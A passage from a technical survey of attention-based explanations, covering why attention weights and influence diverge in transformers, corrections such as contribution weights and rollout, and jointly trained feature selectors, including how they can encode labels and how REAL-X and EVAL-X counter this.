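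Jain and Wallace's results support only half of that claim. As Wiegreffe and Pinter noticed, shuffling the attention weights had a considerable effect on the CNN questions, where attention depends on the question as well as the article. But the correlation between attention weights and gradients on that dataset was 0.20, lower than for most of the single-text classifiers. On natural language inference it was between 0.36 and 0.42, about the same as for film reviews. The model depended more on where it attended when it had a question to answer, but its weights were no better a guide to which words mattered.

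## Why attention and influence come apart in transformers

The classifiers in the early tests had one attention layer, directly before the output. A transformer computes attention in every layer and head, and surrounds it with components that have no attention weights. So there are more ways for an input with a large attention weight to have little influence on the output, or the reverse.

### The vector behind the weight

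An attention head multiplies each weight by a value vector, and a learned matrix then converts the sum into the form that the layer passes on. Both steps are linear, so we can apply that matrix to the value vectors first. The head's output at position $i$ is then

$$o_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\tilde v_j$$

where $\tilde v_j$ is the projected value vector. In the recurrent classifier, the last layer reduced each value vector to one number, the token's content. Here the sum is a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries, so direction matters as well as size. Two entries are enough to show the effect:

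| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Projected value vector | (0.1, 0) | (2, 1) | (−2, 1) |
| Weight times vector | (0.05, 0) | (0.6, 0.3) | (−0.4, 0.2) |

Token A gets half the attention but adds almost nothing to the output, because its value vector is close to zero. Tokens B and C have long value vectors that partly cancel in the first entry, where B adds 0.6 and C subtracts 0.4. The output is (0.25, 0.5), and the attention weights alone don't show either effect.

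Short value vectors and cancellation both occur in real models. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) measured value vectors in LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. Attention weights and the relative length of the value vectors had a correlation of −0.29 on a logarithmic scale, so heavily weighted tokens tend to have shorter vectors. The cosine similarity between value vectors and the output, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones, averaged about 0.01, so cancellation is common.

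A mathematical analysis shows that the gap opens even in a very simple model. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, studied a text classifier with a single attention layer, several heads and a linear output. They derived explicit formulas for gradient scores and for LIME in terms of the model's parameters. For one head, with the query $q$ held fixed, the gradient of the output $f$ with respect to the vector $e_t$ that represents token $t$ works out as

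$$\nabla_{e_t} f=\alpha_t\left[W_v^{T}W_\ell^{T}+\frac{c_t-f}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,W_k^{T}q\right]$$

Here $W_v$ and $W_k$ produce the values and keys, $W_\ell$ is the output layer, and $c_t$ is the token's content. The attention weight only multiplies the terms in brackets. The first term is the effect of changing the content. The second is the effect of changing how much attention the token receives, and it has the same factor, $\alpha_t(c_t-f)$, that gave −0.36, +0.48 and −0.11 in the earlier three-token model.

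The output layer $W_\ell$ plays no part in computing the attention weights. Reversing its sign therefore reverses the classifier's prediction on every text but leaves the heatmap unchanged, while the gradient changes sign.

Lopardo and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with the sentence "attention based explanations are popular but questionable". Taking the average or maximum of attention over the heads ranks "popular" first, but neither LIME nor any of the gradient methods does. Only LIME and gradient times input show "questionable" contributing negatively. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that post-hoc methods, which analyse a model after training, capture more useful insights than attention weights. The formulas prove that the two kinds of score measure different things, but which is more useful depends on what the reader wants to know. Attention weights can't show the direction of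 a word's effect.

### Tokens that collect attention

In large language models, the largest attention weights often fall on the first token, which is usually just a marker for the beginning of the text. Xiao and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks in 2023. A common explanation is that the softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1, so the head must assign weight somewhere even when no token is relevant, and a token with a short value vector adds little to the head's output.

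Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that LLaMA-3.1-8B gives the first token 71 per cent of its attention on average. The first token accounts for only 14 per cent of the influence on the layer's output, by their own measure (explained below). In a LLaMA model with about a billion parameters, the figures are 63 and 24 per cent.

They also dispute that sinks are passive. The first token's value vector points slightly away from the others, with an average cosine of about −0.2, while the other tokens' vectors have a cosine of about +0.2 with each other. So the sink partly cancels what the rest of the text adds. They approximate the length of a head's output as

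$$\|o_i\|\approx\sqrt{\alpha^2 s^2+2\alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma+(1-\alpha)^2\kappa^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on the sink, $s$ the length of its value vector, $\kappa$ the length of the mixture of all other value vectors, and $\gamma$ the dot product of the two. Take $s=0.3$, $\kappa=1$ and a cosine of −0.2, which makes $\gamma=-0.06$. The output is then shortest, at 0.27, when the sink has 88 per cent of the attention. At 100 per cent it is longer again, at 0.30. More attention to the sink can therefore mean either more or less suppression.

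To test whether this affects the model's predictions, Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the first token's value vector step by step. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, rose steadily as the vector shrank, which shows that LLaMA-3.1-8B depends on the vector. The result is weaker evidence that suppression is the reason for this dependence, because later layers may have adapted to a constant that was always present in training.

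### What a position already contains

A heatmap for a higher layer labels each position with the word that entered there, even though the vector at that position now also contains information from other words. For example, in layer 1 of a two-layer model, position 2 might give a weight of 0.8 to token 1 and 0.2 to itself, while position 1 attends only to itself. If position 2 then gives 0.1 to position 1 and 0.9 to itself in layer 2, the layer 2 heatmap shows 90 per cent of the weight on token 2. But when the two layers' weights are multiplied, token 1 supplies $0.1+0.9\times0.8=0.82$, or 82 per cent, of the mixture.

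In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how much each hidden vector in BERT, a twelve-layer transformer, mixes information from different input tokens. They took the gradient of each hidden vector with respect to each input token, and calculated each token's share of the summed gradient lengths. The median share for the input token at the same position as the hidden vector was 30.6 per cent after the first layer, 14.4 per cent after the sixth and 10.7 per cent after the last. In the last two layers, a different token had the largest share at 30 per cent of positions.

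The last layer's vectors still carry information about the original words. A linear map trained on them identified the right input token in the same sentence 93 per cent of the time. Most of the added context also came from close neighbours. So the word labelling a position on a heatmap is usually the largest single contributor to that position's vector, but it doesn't supply most of the content. Gradient shares measure sensitivity and have no sign, so they are only a rough guide to how much of each word's information a vector holds.

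Much of what reaches the output never passes through an attention weight in the layer on display. If we leave out the normalisation steps, a layer updates the vector $x_i$ at each position as follows:

$$x_i'=x_i+o_i,\qquad x_i''=x_i'+\text{FFN}(x_i')$$

where $o_i$ now combines the outputs of all heads and FFN is the feed-forward network. Suppose that, along the direction that decides between two classes, the incoming vector measures 1.5, attention adds 0.1 and the feed-forward network adds −0.9, for a result of 0.7. A perfect account of the attention layer would explain the 0.1. The heatmap has no bearing on the 1.5, which the residual connection carried past this layer, or on the 0.9 that the feed-forward network took away.

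Lopardo and colleagues cite evidence that these other parts can make up for uninformative attention. In a study by Li and colleagues of how transformers learn topics, a model with uniform attention still came close to the best possible loss because its other components compensated. Lopardo and colleagues also cite work on recognising balanced brackets, which found that a single layer's attention pattern can be nearly random in a model that remains accurate. Researchers can use circuit analysis to work out which components are responsible.

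### Weights that the output does not determine

The previous section's alternative heatmaps have a counterpart in transformers, which Brunner and colleagues derived from linear algebra. Within one head, every value vector lies in a space whose dimension $d_v$, the head dimension, is 64 in BERT. If a text has more than 64 tokens, the value vectors can't all be independent of one another. Some changes to the weights then cancel exactly. Write $A$ for the matrix of attention weights, $T$ for the matrix of projected value vectors and $\tilde A$ for the change:

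$$\tilde A\,T=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad (A+\tilde A)\,T=A\,T$$

The new weights must also sum to 1 and stay non-negative. Requiring them to sum to 1 removes one dimension. Softmax makes every original weight positive, so a small enough change keeps them all non-negative. For a text of $d_s$ tokens, each row of weights can therefore vary in at least $d_s-d_v-1$ dimensions without affecting the output. The three-token classifier has $d_v=1$, which leaves the single dimension found earlier. A 512-token text in BERT leaves 447 dimensions.

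Brunner and colleagues proposed a correction called effective attention, which removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the head's output:

$$A^{\perp}=A-\text{Projection}_{\text{LN}(T)}A$$

LN($T$) is the set of all changes that $T$ maps to zero. Effective and raw attention were identical in texts of up to 64 tokens, but beyond that their correlation fell as texts grew longer. In BERT's middle layers, raw attention peaks at the separator token that marks the end of a sentence. This peak disappears in effective attention, which fits Clark and colleagues' earlier suggestion that attending to the separator does nothing.

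The correction gives the three-token classifier, whose contents are 0.1, 3 and −0.5, effective weights of 0.007, 0.201 and −0.033. These reproduce the logit of 0.62, but they no longer sum to 1 and are proportional to the contents. A token with almost no attention could therefore rank first if its content were large. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection, "efficient" attention, which restores a unique answer and keeps the weights a probability distribution.

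In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) objected that an attention head may be unable to produce the alternative weights. A head computes its raw scores from queries and keys that are only 64 entries long, so the rank of the score matrix (its number of independent rows) is at most 64. They built 1,000 alternatives for each of a set of film reviews between 66 and 128 tokens long, and every alternative required a higher rank than the head could produce. This resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to weights that no trained model would generate.

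Testing random alternatives can't show that the weights are unique, because other alternatives may satisfy the rank limit, and Bhardwaj and colleagues accept that the weights may not be unique. They also tested a design with value vectors of 512 entries, which kept the weights unique in reviews of up to about 380 tokens. On ten classification datasets, this design was generally at least as accurate as the standard one. On IMDb, with keys of the usual length, its accuracy was 0.877, compared with 0.803 for the standard design. With keys of length 1, the standard design rose to 0.884 and the new one to 0.888, so these tasks may not depend much on attention.

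Of all the causes, this one does the least damage to a heatmap, since the displayed weights are still the ones the head used.

### Corrections within one layer

The simplest repair, from Kobayashi and colleagues (2020), multiplies each attention weight by the length of the projected value vector:

$$\alpha_{ij}\,\|\tilde v_j\|$$

For tokens A, B and C above, this gives 0.05, 0.67 and 0.45. The score is exactly how far the head's output moves if we set that token's value vector to zero and leave the attention weights unchanged. It corrects for near-zero value vectors, including those of some attention sinks. It has no sign, so it can't distinguish a token that builds up the output from one that cancels it.

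Contribution weights, the measure that Cunningham and Muça Cirone introduced, add direction. The computation projects each weighted value vector onto the layer's combined output $o_i$ and divides by that output's squared length:

$$c_{ij}=\frac{\langle o_i,\alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2}=\alpha_{ij}\cdot\frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\cdot\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j)$$

The scores can be negative, and they sum to 1 over all tokens and heads together. A head that adds little to the layer therefore gets a small share, whereas an average of attention weights counts every head equally.

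For tokens after the first in LLaMA-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained 45 per cent of the variance in contribution weights, attention times relative length explained 58 per cent, and attention times cosine explained 83 per cent. For the first token, attention alone explained only 8 per cent, while length times cosine explained 73 per cent.

Tokens A, B and C have contribution weights of 0.04, 0.96 and 0. C's weight is zero because its weighted vector, (−0.4, 0.2), is at right angles to the output and so adds nothing in the output's direction. But setting C's value vector to zero changes the output from (0.25, 0.5) to (0.65, 0.3), a turn of 39 degrees. C's effect is strongly negative if a later layer uses only the first entry, and positive if it uses only the second. A contribution weight describes a token's part in the layer's output, not in the model's answer, and it doesn't correct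 for mixing in earlier layers or for the residual and feed-forward paths.

### Corrections across layers

In *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022) listed ways to combine heads and layers into one score per word. One can average the heads, multiply them or select one, do the same for the layers, and then extract scores from the resulting matrix in one of four ways. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 14 options for heads, 14 for layers and 4 for extraction, which gives $14\times14\times4=784$ possible heatmaps of one prediction. No combination was consistently best, so they used a removal-based measure to search for the most faithful one for each text. Other methods learn the combination from data.

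Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, addresses mixing. It averages the heads in each layer, adds the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, halves the result and multiplies the layers together:

$$\hat A_l=\tfrac12\,(A_l+I),\qquad R=\hat A_L\,\hat A_{L-1}\cdots\hat A_1$$

In the two-layer example, rollout gives token 1 a share of $0.05+0.95\times0.4=0.43$, or 43 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in the raw heatmap and 82 per cent in the product without residual connections. Mylonas and colleagues are right that rollout includes residual connections, although Mondal and Jagtap (2026) write in *In Transformer We Trust?* that it ignores skip connections, which are the same thing. Rollout's weakness is that it fixes the residual path's share of each layer's result at one half. If that share were three quarters, token 1's share would fall to 22 per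 cent.

Rollout leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, and it gives attention sinks even more weight than raw attention does. Suppose every later position gives the first token 70 per cent of its attention in each of twelve layers, and the first token attends only to itself. Rollout gives half the weight in each layer to the residual connection, so each layer moves 35 per cent of the remaining share to the first token. After twelve layers, the first token has 99.4 per cent of the total.

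Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, treats the layers as a network of pipes with the attention weights as capacities, and computes the largest flow from each input token. Mondal and Jagtap report that both methods agreed with the model's predictions better than raw attention did. Lopardo and colleagues cite a proof by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky that attention flows are Shapley values, at least within a layer, and that raw attention weights are not. Shapley values divide up a chosen quantity, in this case the flow, which may not be the quantity the reader cares about.

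Relevance propagation starts from the output instead. It begins with the score of the class in question and passes it backwards, dividing it at each step in proportion to what each input contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j$$

where $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ added to unit $j$. The total stays the same from layer to layer. In the example with 1.5, 0.1 and −0.9, the feed-forward network gets −129 per cent of the relevance and the sum of the other two gets 229 per cent. Large contributions that nearly cancel can thus produce enormous scores.

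Chefer and colleagues (2021) adapted the method to transformers. For each head, they multiply the relevance of every attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, and set negative products to zero. They then average over heads, add the identity matrix and multiply the layers together, as in rollout. Mondal and Jagtap report that in image classifiers this produces a different map for each class, so in a picture of two animals it can highlight only the one that the class names. Rollout gives the same map for every class. Because Chefer and colleagues' method discards negative products, its maps don't show evidence against the class. AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) adds rules for the softmax and for the product of attention weights and values, so that relevance also reaches the queries and keys.

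In principle, relevance propagation addresses more of the causes than the other corrections do, because it follows residual and feed-forward paths as well as attention. However, its scores depend on the chosen propagation rule, which Sarpong and Commey treat as part of the score's definition. They note that in ReLU networks without bias terms, a common version gives the same result as multiplying the gradient by the input.

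### A comparison on four language models

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested whether their correction identifies the tokens a model needs. They compared raw attention, attention times value length, that product divided by the length of the layer's output, and the absolute contribution weight. They tested Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B on texts from GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages).

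For each head, they scored a token by its average weight over all later positions, then set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-scoring tokens to zero in every layer. They measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency by the change in perplexity rather than in the probability of a predicted class. Contribution weights performed best on both measures in nearly all conditions, and raw attention generally performed worst. Adding direction produced the largest improvement. The results are plotted as curves without numerical values, so the order of the methods is clearer than the size of the gains. They also tested LLaMA-3.1-8B on question answering and other language tasks, where they could remove more before accuracy dropped when they used contribution weights to guide the removal.

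The test somewhat favours contribution weights, because zeroing value vectors inside a layer is close to what they compute and the comparison leaves out gradient methods, relevance propagation and LIME. The test also examines vectors at positions, not the words that supplied their content. The advantage of contribution weights shrank and the results became less stable when all layers shared one threshold instead of each having its own.

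The treatment of sinks matters more. In the main experiment, the authors exempted them from removal, reasoning that sinks carry no meaning. When the authors allowed sinks to be removed, deleting the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately. Comprehensiveness is higher when removal has a larger effect, so by that measure the collapse counts in favour of attention. The authors count it against attention because they want a score that finds meaningful words. Both positions are reasonable, but they answer different questions. Sinks are important to the model's operation, but they don't explain why a particular text got its output.

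### Moving attention and watching the output

If attention to certain tokens drives a model's behaviour, then adding attention there should change it. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tried this on GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two LLaMA-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help a model carry context forward, and so added a constant $\delta$ of up to 2 to the raw score of each such token in every layer and head:

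$$A'(q,j)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+B(j)\right)[q,j],\qquad B(j)=\begin{cases}\delta & \text{function token}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

At the strongest setting, mean attention to these tokens rose by 16 per cent in OPT-1.3B, from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and by 24 per cent in LLaMA-1B. These are relative increases in a small average, so the share of all attention that moved was far smaller. GPT-2 and LLaMA-1B showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, and the net effect was about zero. LLaMA-3B got worse by up to 5 points, but in only two runs. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes a computation that happens elsewhere.

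The experiment supports that conclusion less firmly than they suggest. They checked the shift only for tokens five positions back, although they looked for effects up to 90 positions back. A $\delta$ of 2 multiplies a token's exponential by 7.4, so a 16 per cent rise is surprisingly small, and the OPT baseline of 0.0113 equals their average for all tokens at that distance. The outcome measure is also unclear. They report the effects as percentage-point changes in "degradation", but the only formula they give for degradation is the fall in mean attention relative to five positions back, which measures attention rather than the model's predictions.

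Dangal and Shakya's second test measured behaviour directly. Each text stated four facts about invented names, and the model had to prefer the right name to the other three. At a distance of 10 tokens, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-1B both succeeded in about 36 per cent of trials. At 80 tokens, OPT succeeded in 84 per cent and LLaMA in 58.5 per cent. The model that kept more attention also retrieved more, since mean attention at 80 tokens had fallen by 82 per cent in OPT and by 90 per cent in LLaMA. These figures contradict Dangal and Shakya's interpretation, which presents the retrieval result as the opposite of what the attention curves would predict.

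The comparison within each model is better evidence for their view. Both models retrieved the fact more often as it moved further back, while average attention dropped steeply with distance. But moving the fact also changed the spacing between the four facts, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

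## Importance weights and feature selectors trained with the classifier

The corrections in the last section leave the model unchanged and adjust the score afterwards. Engineers can also change the model so that a learned score controls how much of each feature reaches the classifier. Some of these models multiply every feature by a soft weight. Others use a selector, which passes only a few features to a second network, the predictor. The score takes part in the computation, so people often call these models interpretable by construction, though the construction guarantees less than the phrase suggests.

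### A score for each word

To counter the mixing of words in hidden states, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, added a score $s_t$ that depends only on the word at position $t$ and not on its context:

$$h_\alpha=\sum_t \alpha_t\,s_t\,h_t$$

The simplest version of the method, Task-Scaling (TaSc), learns one coefficient for each word in the vocabulary. It multiplies the word's embedding (the vector that represents the word before any context) by that coefficient and adds up the entries to get the word's score, $s_t$. The word "waste" therefore has the same score in every review. Other versions learn a coefficient for each entry of the embedding, or pass the scaled embedding through a small convolutional network. The coefficients are trained together with the rest of the classifier,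 and the paper describes no separate objective for them. The score $s_t$ can be negative or greater than 1.

The tests covered five datasets, five encoders and two attention mechanisms. Chrysostomou and Aletras ranked the words of each text, removed them from the text itself and recorded when the predicted class changed. They used three of Serrano and Smith's rankings: attention weight, gradient, and the product of the two. These are the average results for additive attention and the simplest version of TaSc:

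| Ranking | Decisions changed by removing the top word, without / with TaSc | Share of words removed before the decision changes, without / with TaSc |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 8.4% / 7.3% | 44% / 39% |
| Gradient | 8.2% / 10.2% | 36% / 21% |
| Weight times gradient | 11.7% / 14.0% | 32% / 17% |

TaSc made the plain attention weight slightly worse at finding the most important word, and the same happened with dot-product attention. The formula suggests this is because a heatmap of $\alpha_t$ leaves out the new score, $s_t$. With a linear output layer, each word adds $\alpha_t s_t c_t$ to the logit, where $c_t$ is the word's content. The derivative with respect to $\alpha_t$ is $s_t c_t$, so the gradient does include the score.

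Chrysostomou and Aletras also compared weight times gradient with word omission, gradient times input and integrated gradients. With weight times gradient, fewer words had to be removed to change the model's decision in 40 of 50 combinations of dataset, encoder and attention mechanism. But they computed it on models with TaSc and the other scores on models without it. They report that the other scores also usually needed fewer removals when the model had TaSc. Part of the advantage therefore comes from TaSc making the model's decisions easier to change, perhaps because they depend on fewer words. That may be useful, since accuracy barely fell, but the comparison doesn't show that attention is the better score for any given model.

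### Weights on the columns of a table

Tables avoid one difficulty of text, because a weight can multiply a column's own value before anything has mixed it with the others. Škrlj, Džeroski and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Importance Estimation with Self-Attention Networks*, built a classifier whose input layer does this. With a single attention head, the layer's output is

$$\Omega(x)=x\otimes\text{softmax}(Wx+b)$$

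where $\otimes$ multiplies entry by entry. Two ordinary layers then turn the result into a prediction. Training for the classification task also sets $W$ and $b$.

Škrlj and colleagues get one importance score per column by averaging the weights over all rows, or only over the rows the network classified correctly. Their "global" version uses no data rows and applies the softmax to the diagonal of $W$. That version is hard to justify, because the entry $W_{jj}$ measures only how much a rise in column $j$ raises the column's own raw score. A column that gets a large, constant weight from $b$ could have a diagonal entry of zero.

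Škrlj and colleagues tested the rankings by training a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on the top-ranked features. On a leukaemia dataset with 7,070 gene measurements and 77 cases, the attention ranking beat three established methods by more than 15 per cent. It did less well on some smaller datasets, and they suggest that these held too little data, but this fits poorly with the leukaemia result, which came from the fewest cases of all. Like Wiegreffe and Pinter's MLP test, this test shows only that the top-ranked features are informative, not that the original model relied on them.

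Shaninah, Baraka and Mohd Noor (2024) describe a later, more elaborate way to compute the scores in *Iterative Feature Exclusion Ranking for Deep Tabular Learning*. Their method blanks out one column at a time, computes attention scores for all columns each time, and averages the results. A softmax turns the averages into final scores, which multiply the columns before they enter the predictor. Shaninah and colleagues point out that every column keeps a score, so despite the method's name, none is excluded from the prediction.

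A small score of this kind doesn't show that the model ignored the column. If column $j$ has value $x_j$, score $s_j$ and coefficient $w_j$ in the next layer, it contributes

$$w_j\,s_j\,x_j$$

A score of 0.02 with a coefficient of 50 in the next layer has the same effect as a score of 0.5 with a coefficient of 2. In a table with 20 columns, such as the customer records that Shaninah and colleagues used, the average score is 0.05, so the next layer has to learn coefficients large enough to compensate. The units of measurement also matter, unless someone standardises the columns first.

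A column can also affect the prediction by changing the weights of other columns. In the network of Škrlj and colleagues, each raw score depends on the whole row. Suppose column 3 has almost no weight, but its value determines whether column 1 or column 2 gets most of the weight. The prediction may then depend heavily on column 3, although it ranks last by score.

### Exact zeros

Since small weights are ambiguous, some researchers have tried to make models more interpretable by pushing most weights to exactly zero. Sparsemax, a common replacement for softmax, picks the set of non-negative weights summing to 1 that lies closest to the raw scores:

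$$\text{sparsemax}(e)=\arg\min_{p}\,\|p-e\|^2$$

The three-token model had raw scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0, which softmax turns into 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Because the top score exceeds the second by more than 1, sparsemax turns them into 1, 0 and 0, and the heatmap highlights only one word.

In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested whether such heatmaps identify a small set of influential words. They found no such set in a BiLSTM and a transformer on three text-classification datasets. A weight of zero removes a hidden state from the mixture, but other hidden states may carry information about the same word. To measure this, they calculated how evenly the influence on each hidden state was spread over the input words, from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (every word has the same influence). For the BiLSTM on IMDb, the average was 0.71 with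 softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. In the other models, sparsemax lowered the average by at most 0.10.

Meister and colleagues then varied the sparsity with a setting $\lambda$, where a higher value gives more zeros. On IMDb, attention agreed less with gradient and leave-one-out scores as it became sparser. They suspect that training with sparser attention spreads information over more hidden states. They also state that importance spread over more input words as sparsity increased, but the correlations they report between $\lambda$ and the spread, from −0.41 to −0.94, would mean that importance became more concentrated. The effect on the inputs is therefore unclear, but the drop in agreement is still evidence against sparse heatmaps as explanations.

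TabNet, a network for tables that Arik and Pfister introduced in 2019, applies sparsemax to the columns instead. It processes a row in several steps, and at each step it multiplies the columns by a learned mask. Training adds a penalty for masks that aren't sparse to the usual classification loss. Arik and Pfister tested the masks partly on artificial data whose relevant columns they knew. A zero for a column in every mask is much stronger evidence than a zero over hidden states, because the column's value never passes through a mask. However, the network computes the masks from the row, so a masked column may still affect which others get through.

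### How a selector and a predictor train together

Hard selection makes the separation complete. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola proposed the best-known design for text in 2016 and called the selected words a rationale. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, describe how it works. The selector $g$ reads the whole text and outputs a probability for each word. A random draw from these probabilities gives a mask $M$ of zeros and ones. Multiplying the text by the mask blanks out the unselected words, and the predictor $p$ classifies what is left:

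$$M=g(X),\qquad Z=M\odot X,\qquad \hat Y=p(Z)$$

Both networks are trained to reduce the predictor's classification error. A random draw of zeros and ones has no gradient, so in practice engineers use a smooth approximation that lets the error adjust the selector as well.

With this loss alone, the selector could simply pass the whole text. Liu and colleagues therefore add a penalty that many rationale models share:

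$$\Omega(M)=\lambda_1\left|\frac{\|M\|_1}{l}-r\right|+\lambda_2\sum_{t=2}^{l}|M_t-M_{t-1}|$$

Here $l$ is the length of the text and $r$ is the share of words that the designer wants to keep. The second term counts the switches between kept and dropped words, which favours phrases over scattered words. Keeping three neighbouring words in the middle of a text adds two switches, while keeping three separate words there adds six.

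L2X (Chen and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea to features of any kind and derives it from information theory. It looks for the subset $S$ of features with the highest mutual information with the label, which is the amount by which seeing those features reduces uncertainty about the label. Nobody can compute this directly for a complex dataset, but any predictor $q$ gives a lower bound:

$$I(Y;X_S)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X_S)\;\ge\;H(Y)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log q(Y\mid X_S)\bigr]$$

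$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. $H(Y)$ doesn't depend on the selection, so raising the bound means raising the log-probability that the predictor gives to the right answer. L2X sets a fixed limit on the number of features. INVASE (Yoon and colleagues, 2019) instead switches each feature on or off independently and charges a price $\lambda$ for each one it shows. As Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write it, the objective to maximise is

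$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log q(y\mid m(x,s))-\lambda\|s\|_0\bigr]$$

where $s$ is the mask, $m(x,s)$ the masked input and $\|s\|_0$ the number of features shown. The target $y$ can be the true label or the output of an already trained model.

### What hard selection guarantees

Descriptions of these models tend to overstate what the models guarantee. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) says that limiting the classifier to the rationale ensures that the selected words "were responsible for the classification". Liu and colleagues describe a "certification of exclusion", under which unselected input contributes nothing to the prediction.

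Both statements hold for the predictor but not for the whole model, whose output is

$$\hat y=p\bigl(g(x)\odot x\bigr)$$

The input $x$ appears twice, once in the selector and once, masked, in the predictor. Changing an unselected feature can't change the prediction if we hold the mask fixed, but it may if we run the selector again, because the selector sees the whole input and may produce a different mask. So if a word is unselected, a reader can conclude that its value never entered the predictor, but not that the decision would have been the same without it.

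### When the selection itself carries the answer

The predictor's input contains the values of the selected features and also reveals which features were selected. The selector and predictor can use the selection itself to score well with meaningless explanations, a failure known as encoding.

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives an example in which a model must distinguish bacterial pneumonia from a common cold. The selector reads the full patient record. When the record makes pneumonia more likely, it passes the patient's height to the predictor, and otherwise it passes the hair colour. The predictor then only needs to check whether the height field has a value and, if it does, answer pneumonia.

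Suppose that the two illnesses are equally common and that the selector internally classifies 95 per cent of patients correctly. The predictor is then also right for 95 per cent, but the explanation shown to a doctor is either a height of 170 cm or brown hair, neither of which has any bearing on the diagnosis. Anyone who had only those values and didn't know how the selector worked would be right half the time.

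The mutual-information objective doesn't rule this out, because the predictor receives both the set $S$ and the values $X_S$. What training can increase is the information in the pair, which splits into two parts:

$$I(Y;S,X_S)=I(Y;S)+I(Y;X_S\mid S)$$

In the example, the choice of field provides 0.71 of the 1 bit needed to identify the illness, and the values provide none. The loss depends only on the sum of these two amounts.

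Limiting the number of features makes this problem worse, because the selector can encode the label in fewer features than real evidence would require. Jethani and colleagues proved that if the features determine the label exactly, and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under a per-feature penalty selects at most one feature for each input. Images in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, so the choice of one pixel can transmit up to 9.6 bits, while identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3. L2X, limited to one pixel, reached an accuracy of 96.0 per cent, although the value of a single pixel gives almost no information about which digit someone wrote.

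Encoding can also be less obvious. Jethani and colleagues describe how a doctor might use troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, to predict whether a patient with chest pain will survive. An abnormal value makes cardiac imaging the relevant evidence, while a normal value suggests looking at a chest X-ray. A selector can use the troponin value to choose which image to pass to the predictor, but leave out the value itself. The predictor can then infer from the type of image whether troponin was normal or abnormal. The selected image is relevant, but the explanation omits the troponin value that made it so.

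According to *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023), selectors trained jointly with the classifier very commonly encode the predicted label in their choice of features. Accuracy is then useless as a check on the explanation, because the encoding keeps accuracy high.

### Training the predictor on random subsets

Jethani and colleagues proposed a remedy that keeps the predictor from learning the code. REAL-X trains the predictor on inputs in which each feature stays visible with probability one half, regardless of the input:

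$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\text{Bernoulli}(0.5)}\bigl[\log q_\theta(y\mid m(x,r))\bigr]$$

The selector trains on the earlier objective, but its choices are never used to train the predictor. In the pneumonia example, the predictor would see height alone equally often for both illnesses, so it would learn to answer 50 per cent from height alone. The selector would then gain nothing by showing only the height.

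EVAL-X uses the same kind of training for a separate evaluator, which grades selections from any method. A model retrained on the selector's own masked inputs wouldn't serve, because it could learn the code as well. Here are the results on MNIST:

| Method | Accuracy of the method's own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
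| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |

L2X falls almost to chance. Jethani and colleagues built BASE-X as a control with the same optimiser and penalty as REAL-X but with joint training, so the difference between the BASE-X and REAL-X rows comes from how the predictor is trained. BASE-X encoded some digits by selecting a few pixels or none, since an empty image can also serve as a code.

In recognising an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0 to 54.0 per cent and BASE-X's from 74.3 to 51.7. About half the images showed the condition, so both were close to guessing. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 images by whether the selected regions sufficed for a diagnosis. REAL-X ranked best, with an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29. This agrees with the EVAL-X results on MNIST, although the radiologists judged how useful the regions were to a person, which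 doesn't show whether the model used them.

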